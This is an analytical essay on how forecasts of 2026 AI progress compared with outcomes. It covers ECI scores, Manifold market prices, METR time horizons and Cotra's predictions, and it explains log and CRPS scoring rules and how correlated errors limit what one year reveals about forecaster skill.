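The AI Futures Project used similar numbers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published after Claude Opus 5 came out in late July. Its model of when AI will automate programming starts from an ECI of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. These inputs are not a forecast for 31 December, but five months of growth at that rate would give about 167. GPT-6 Astra had that score by early September. One of the project's forecasters had warned that the inputs might miss faster-than-trend progress in 2026, citing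 rumours that companies could still gain a lot from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

#### What traders expected

Manifold's market gives a full probability distribution. The table shows its prices on 25 March and 19 April 2026, when it had 24 and 28 traders. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Top ECI score | 25 March | 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
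| 155–160 | 4% | 1.9% |
| 160–165 | 11% | 6% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180–185 | 7% | 11% |
| 185 and above | 7% | 8% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each bucket, the median was about 172 in March and 174 in April. No model set an official record between those dates. Traders may have reacted to the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the prices alone aren't enough to confirm this.

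The April median equals the current top score, so the market has done better than Cotra so far. The traders had three more months of information, but that was not their only advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on both dates, and adding 14 points a year to its score gives about 170 for the end of December. The traders expected a higher score than that, and the current top score already exceeds it. They also gave a 45% chance of a score of 175 or more, which would still require a new record or an upward revision.

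#### The AA Index

There is even less of a record to check for the AA Index. Metaculus asked forecasters what the index's top score would be on 31 August 2026. The correct answer was most likely 63, the score that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 on 6 August, because the next version of the index did not come out until 4 September.

An administrator voided two older questions, so they never received an answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI’s highest scoring* (2025) opened in May 2025, when OpenAI's best model was o4-mini, with a score of 70. A matching question from the same group asked about DeepSeek, whose R1 model then scored 60. Both questions were due to close at the end of 2025.

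Voided questions can distort a track record. If changes to a benchmark make administrators more likely to void a question, the surviving questions overrepresent stable measures, which are easier to forecast.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked them to forecast the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026, using the stricter standard of 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public.

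The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate and slower than the pace since 2024. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the experts', with more than seven months to go. The experts would be right only if the record barely changed for the rest of the year.

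Cotra had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast was much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by year-end, if METR could measure a horizon that long.

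This apparent miss is hard to score because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A question about the horizon may therefore have no precise answer, even if progress is fast.

Her ECI and horizon forecasts can be checked against each other. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, her expected gain of 15 points means three doublings, to about 39 hours. At 6.5 points per doubling, which fits the data since 2024 better, the same gain gives about 24 hours, which matches her forecast. The two forecasts were therefore consistent, but they relied largely on the same assumption about the pace of AI progress, so both would be too low if progress was faster than she expected.

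In August, Cotra reviewed ten qualitative forecasts in another Planned Obsolescence post. AI models did much of the checking. AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which she had given about an 80% chance of happening during the year. They were still far from organising a 100-guest wedding, which she had given about a 20% chance. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

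### Scoring a whole distribution

The distance between a median and the outcome doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. A scoring rule evaluates all the probabilities. Good rules are proper, which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p

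A forecast of 100% for the correct bucket scores 0, and lower probabilities give negative scores. The table shows how the Manifold prices would score if the top ECI score ended in either of the two most likely buckets. It also includes the trend forecast as of 31 December 2025 and a forecast that gives all eight buckets equal probability.

| Forecast | Probability of 170–175 | Probability of 175–180 | Log score if 170–175 | Log score if 175–180 |
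|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 25 March | 29% | 19% | −1.24 | −1.66 |
| Manifold, 19 April | 28% | 26% | −1.28 | −1.35 |
| Trend, end of 2025 | 26% | 13% | −1.33 | −2.06 |
| Equal probabilities | 12.5% | 12.5% | −2.08 | −2.08 |

A one-point difference in the final index score can change which forecaster looks skilful. If the year ends at 174, the March prices will score slightly better than the April ones, even though the April median was closer. If a small revision raises the index to 175, the April prices will score clearly better, and the trend forecast will score barely better than equal probabilities.

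The log score also gives no credit for being close. If the outcome is 175, a forecaster gains nothing from having put 90% on 170–175 instead of on "below 155". The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects this:

CRPS = ∫ (Q(x) − H(x))² dx

Q(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. H(x) is 0 for values below the actual outcome and 1 for values at or above it. The score measures the gap between the forecast and perfect foresight at every value of x, so a lower score is better.

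Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a score of exactly 170 and 50% to 180, and the outcome is 174. Between 170 and 174, Q is 0.5 and H is 0, so the squared gap of 0.25 over 4 points adds 1.0. Between 174 and 180, Q is 0.5 and H is 1, which adds 0.25 × 6, or 1.5. The CRPS is the sum, 2.5 points. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 170 alone would score 4.

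The next table shows how a forecast's spread affects its score under both rules. Each forecast is a normal distribution centred on 169, and the outcome is 174. The log score here uses the probability density at 174.

| Standard deviation | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.9 | −4.7 |
| 6 points | 3.0 | −3.1 |
| 20 points | 5.2 | −3.9 |

Both rules favour the 6-point spread. Compared with the CRPS, the log score penalises the overconfident forecast more and the vague one less. The CRPS is fairer for a question with wide buckets and a top score near the edge of one, because a tiny change in the outcome can't greatly change the forecast's score.

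### What one year shows about skill

One outcome is too little evidence to identify a skilful forecaster, even with a good scoring rule. Suppose two people forecast the 2026 ECI with a standard deviation of 6 points, one centred on 169 and the other on 174. If the outcome is 174, the second forecast's probability density at that value is exp(5² / (2 × 6²)), or 1.4, times the first's. Someone who had thought both forecasters equally likely to have the better method should now give the second a probability of only 59%.

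At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost nine years on average, even if the second forecaster had the better method and stayed 5 points above the first each year, but the ECI frontier has only three and a half years of standard data.

More questions per year help less than it seems, because the same models and the same overall pace affect many of the answers. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the final scores on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. If each pair of questions has a correlation ρ between its forecast errors, n questions carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as this number of independent ones:

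effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors on five questions have a correlation of 0.5, the five are equivalent to about 1.7 independent questions. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the survey missed in both directions, which suggests that the true correlation is well below 1.

Correlation also makes impressive winning streaks common. If the five outcomes were independent coin tosses, an optimist would beat an equally skilled pessimist on all five in about one year out of 32, but this would happen in about half of all years if the overall pace of progress decided every question.

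Epoch's comparison of short-timeline and long-timeline respondents has the same limitation. The t-test behind the 39% figure treats respondents as independent, but they were all forecasting the same few events. A clear difference between the groups would mostly have shown whose outlook fit 2025. Finding no clear difference is equally weak evidence that the groups forecast equally well, and it is little help in judging whose view of 2030 is right.

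### The claim that forecasters always underestimate progress

The MATH contest is the usual example of experts underestimating AI progress, and there are now others from 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so scores on later sets may be lower, but a gap this large suggests that the experts were too pessimistic.

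Other forecasts clearly overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland compares *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, with what happened. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The review estimates that, across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

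The project later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the comparison, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

The same forecasters can also err in both directions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His team's scenario had been too fast for 2025, but within a year the team decided that its newer forecasts were too slow.

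General statements about "forecasters" combine groups whose accuracy differed. The survey's respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, and their median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were roughly right. The institute's broader panel of experts expected slower progress and underestimated the results by more.

The timing of changes in pace explains much of the remaining forecast error. The ECI frontier gained less in 2025 than in 2024, and forecasts that extrapolated recent progress into 2025 were often right or somewhat too high. The frontier then gained more in 2026, and similar forecasts were too low. If this explanation is correct, forecasters mainly miss changes of pace, and they will overestimate progress whenever it slows. Two years are too few to confirm that, but the 2025 forecasts already show that forecasters don't always underestimate progress.

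A fixed upward correction would be risky. Raising the expected gain by a third would have moved Cotra's forecast from 169 to 174, which matches the November score. The same correction would have moved the survey's SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to 93%, further above the actual result of 80.9%.
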